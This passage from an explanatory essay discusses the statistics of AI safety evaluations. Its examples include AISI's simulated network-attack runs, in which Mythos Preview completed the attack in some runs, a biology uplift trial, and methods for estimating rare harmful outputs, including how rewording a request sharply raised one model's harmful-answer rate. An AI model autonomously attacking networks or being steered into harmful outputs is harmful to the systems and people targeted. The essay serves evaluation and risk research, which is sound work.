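The newer version is probably stronger, but other results are better evidence of this. It also finished "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that the earlier version could not finish, in 3 of 10 runs. Epoch AI also describes the April version as much stronger than the early one, and says some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 because they were looking at the early version's results.

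The first completion shows, without relying on such comparisons, that the AI can do every step in sequence at least sometimes. AISI concluded that the AI is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks on its own once it has access to them. Three successes in ten attempts also give a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 9% on the success rate. If an attacker can retry freely, 25 independent attempts at 9% would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. For that attacker, it makes little difference whether the rate per attempt is 30% or 60%.

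This reasoning applies only to targets like the simulated network, which had no active defenders and where the AI faced no penalty for setting off alarms. On a defended network, one failed attempt might prevent the AI from trying again.

Earlier failures were much less informative than this success. Failing all ten runs is consistent with a success rate of up to 26%, so an earlier AI might have finished the attack if AISI had given it more runs. AISI also limited each run to 100 million tokens (the units of text that an AI reads and writes), and expects that performance would improve further with more.

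When few runs finish, partial progress can help compare AIs. The first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best at the time. These averages use information from all the runs, but six more steps may add more danger at some points in the attack than at others.

### The randomized biology trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AIs help novices with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AIs from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The AIs had no safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests). Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance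 on five tasks that used harmless materials.

The main outcome, chosen in advance, was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AIs succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). A hierarchical model that Hong and colleagues later fitted to the results of all five tasks gave a more favourable estimate of the AIs' effect.

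| Analysis | Success with AIs relative to internet only | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three core tasks, observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Three core tasks, hierarchical model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical new task, hierarchical model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

These results are compatible. The observed ratio is based on nine successes, and two more in the AI group would have raised it from 0.79 to 1.18. Its interval includes both a large reduction and a more than twofold increase. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of about 19% and 40%. The observed rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

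The first analysis assumes little beyond random assignment, but it provides almost no information about a modest effect. The hierarchical model gains precision through partial pooling, which assumes that the AIs' effects on different tasks are related. On cell culture, 68.8% of participants with AIs succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. Such results pull up the estimate for the core sequence, even though more people completed it without AIs. But there were only five tasks to pool, and the analysis was post hoc. The effects also may not be so similar, since participants' chat logs show that the AIs gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often produced wrong sequences and reagents for cloning.

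The cell culture result also raises the problem of multiple comparisons. Its one-sided p-value was 0.059 among all participants and 0.025 among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Hong and colleagues ran four such tests of individual tasks, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. They didn't correct for this, arguing that each task measures a separate skill. That is defensible for someone who mainly fears missing a danger, but a reader who picks out cell culture because it has the lowest p-value should apply the correction. Hong and colleagues also tested for differences between kinds of participant and found none, but those tests had even less power than the main comparison, so they don't show that AIs help everyone equally.

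For some decisions, the success rate is more useful than the ratio. The Wilson interval for people with AIs runs from 2% to 13%, so most novices like these would fail even with help. The trial used AIs from mid-2025, so this result may not hold for today's AIs. Hong and colleagues also caution against treating it as a worst case, because people with better training or specialised tools could achieve more.

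### What should drive a safety decision

An evaluator has to decide whether the pooled rate or the worst group's rate matters more. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025), a paper mainly from Anthropic, defines measures of both kinds. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output when users send many different requests. Worst-query risk is the highest probability of a harmful output for any one of those requests.

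Aggregate risk is a good measure for harms that add up over ordinary use, such as bad medical advice. For harms that people deliberately seek, the risk in the worst group is a better measure, because those people will look for that group and share it. But an evaluator who acts on the highest observed rate among 20 groups will usually be reacting to chance, as the example with a 2% rate in every group shows.

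An upper bound can account for uncertainty in either rate. The argument for using one is that an observed rate of 0% in a small group is weak evidence that the true rate is low. A rule that approves any AI with no observed failures also rewards small tests, since an AI with a true rate of 10% passes ten runs 35% of the time. Setting a limit on the upper bound instead gives the developer of a safe AI a reason to do more runs. Suppose the bound must be below 5% at 95% confidence, and the AI's true rate is 1%. With 59 runs and no failures allowed, it passes only 55% of the time. With 153 runs and up to three failures allowed, it passes 93% of the time. An AI with a true rate of 5% has at most a 5% chance of passing either test.

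How cautious the bound should be depends on the costs of the two errors. Suppose the loss is proportional to the size of the error, but each point of underestimated danger costs L times as much as a point of overestimated danger. The best estimate is then the rate that has a probability of L/(1 + L) of being too high rather than too low. If all rates were equally likely before the test, a clean result gives these estimates:

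| Cost of underestimating relative to overestimating | 0 failures in 30 runs | 0 failures in 300 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| 19 | 9.2% | 1.0% |
| 99 | 13.8% | 1.5% |

The estimates in the last two rows are deliberately biased upward, and this bias decreases with more data. Shrinking a dangerous group's result towards a lower average usually biases it downward, which is hard to justify when missing a danger is far worse than raising a false alarm.

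Kaur applies the same idea to a choice between deploying and delaying. Let O be the prior odds that the AI is unsafe. After n clean runs, the odds become

O × [(1 − unsafe rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]ⁿ

and the developer should deploy only if they are at most 1/L, where L is now the cost of deploying an unsafe AI relative to that of an unnecessary delay. With even prior odds, L = 100 and an acceptable rate half the unsafe one, this takes 915 clean runs for an unsafe rate of 1%, but 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%. The figures depend on how far apart the two rates are. If an acceptable AI would practically never fail, about half as many runs are enough.

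Kaur also compares the evidence from a clean result with that from a single failure. At an unsafe rate of 1% and 520 runs, the clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence, but both results point towards safety, since an unsafe AI would fail about five times on average and an acceptable one two or three times. With 520 runs, a single failure points towards danger but is weaker evidence than a clean result only if the unsafe rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. If the question is whether an AI can produce a certain output at all, one reproducible case is enough to show that it can, but no number of clean runs can show that it can't.

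A test that better separates unsafe AIs from acceptable ones can provide more evidence than a larger test. If a team of skilled attackers would break 90% of unsafe AIs but only 10% of acceptable ones, one unsuccessful campaign reduces the odds that an AI is unsafe by a factor of nine. At an unsafe rate of 0.1%, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean prompts. If the team would also break 85% of acceptable AIs, its failure reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5. These numbers are illustrative. Real ones are hard to get because the evaluator would have to try the attack on AIs already known to be acceptable or unsafe. A campaign also counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, since each prompt depends on earlier answers.

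### Estimating behaviours too rare to observe

An AI that fails once in a million uses will almost certainly pass any feasible test, but it will fail about once a day if people use it a million times a day. Researchers have tried to estimate such low failure rates by measuring how close each request comes to producing a failure.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small AIs, 10,000 times each. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. In 10,000 attempts per request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of the requests.

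To estimate these small probabilities with fewer samples, they use importance sampling. They alter the AI's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration:

estimate = average of [1 if harmful, 0 if not] × (probability of the answer from the original AI / probability from the altered AI)

If an AI gives harmful answers 1 time in 10,000, a sample of 500 answers will contain none 95% of the time. If the AI is altered to give harmful answers half the time, and each one is 5,000 times as likely as before, about 250 of 500 samples will be harmful. Each is then counted as 1/5,000 of a harmful answer to correct for the increase, so the estimated rate is (250 × 1/5,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues found that their estimates matched those from direct sampling while using one-tenth to one-twentieth as many samples.

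That check covers only probabilities large enough to show up in 10,000 direct samples. Some of the estimates are far smaller, down to 5 in a trillion, so it doesn't confirm them. If the original AI misbehaves in a way that the altered one rarely does, a few hundred samples will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. The method also needs access to the AI's internals and a reliable automatic judge of harm.

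Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the requests in a test to a much larger number of requests. They measure the probability of a harmful output for each request, take the ten highest, and assume that the tail of the distribution follows a Gumbel curve, a standard shape for extreme values. Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in requests moves the logarithm of the highest probability closer to zero by the same factor. If the worst request in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent shrinks by a third each time. The forecast is then about 10⁻²·⁷ for the worst in 10,000 and about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%, for the worst in 100,000.

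The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the starting values. If the worst request in 1,000 had a probability of 10⁻⁴·⁵ instead, the forecast for 100,000 would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%. When Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, its forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these errors concerned tiny probabilities. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests instead of just the most extreme ones.

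Both papers assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, but Angell and colleagues' results show how fragile that assumption is. They had another AI reword each request 25 times without trying to make it better at drawing out a harmful answer. For one request to Phi-4, a small Microsoft AI, the estimated probability of such an answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. An attacker who tries different wordings will soon leave the distribution that the evaluator sampled.

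Angell and colleagues also report that results on 30% of the reworded requests predicted the worst case among the other 70%. This is a mild test because the second set was little more than twice as large as the first and, if the split was random, nearly every original request would have rewordings in both. It shows that the method can predict results for new wordings of familiar requests, but not that it can do so for new kinds of request or for a million users. If none of the 2,300 or so test requests exceeds some level of risk, then by the rule of three, about 1,300 in a million could still exceed it.

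Some failures may be of a type that nobody has thought to look for. The classical Good–Turing method estimates the total probability of unseen failure types by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of runs. If six types have each occurred once in 3,000 runs, the estimate is 0.2% per run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound for this probability that stays valid however often the evaluator checks it. The simulations draw 3,000 sessions at a time from a collection of 4,961, so the true probability is known. A developer can't sample from future use in the same way, and a new group of users could bring failures that the bound doesn't cover.
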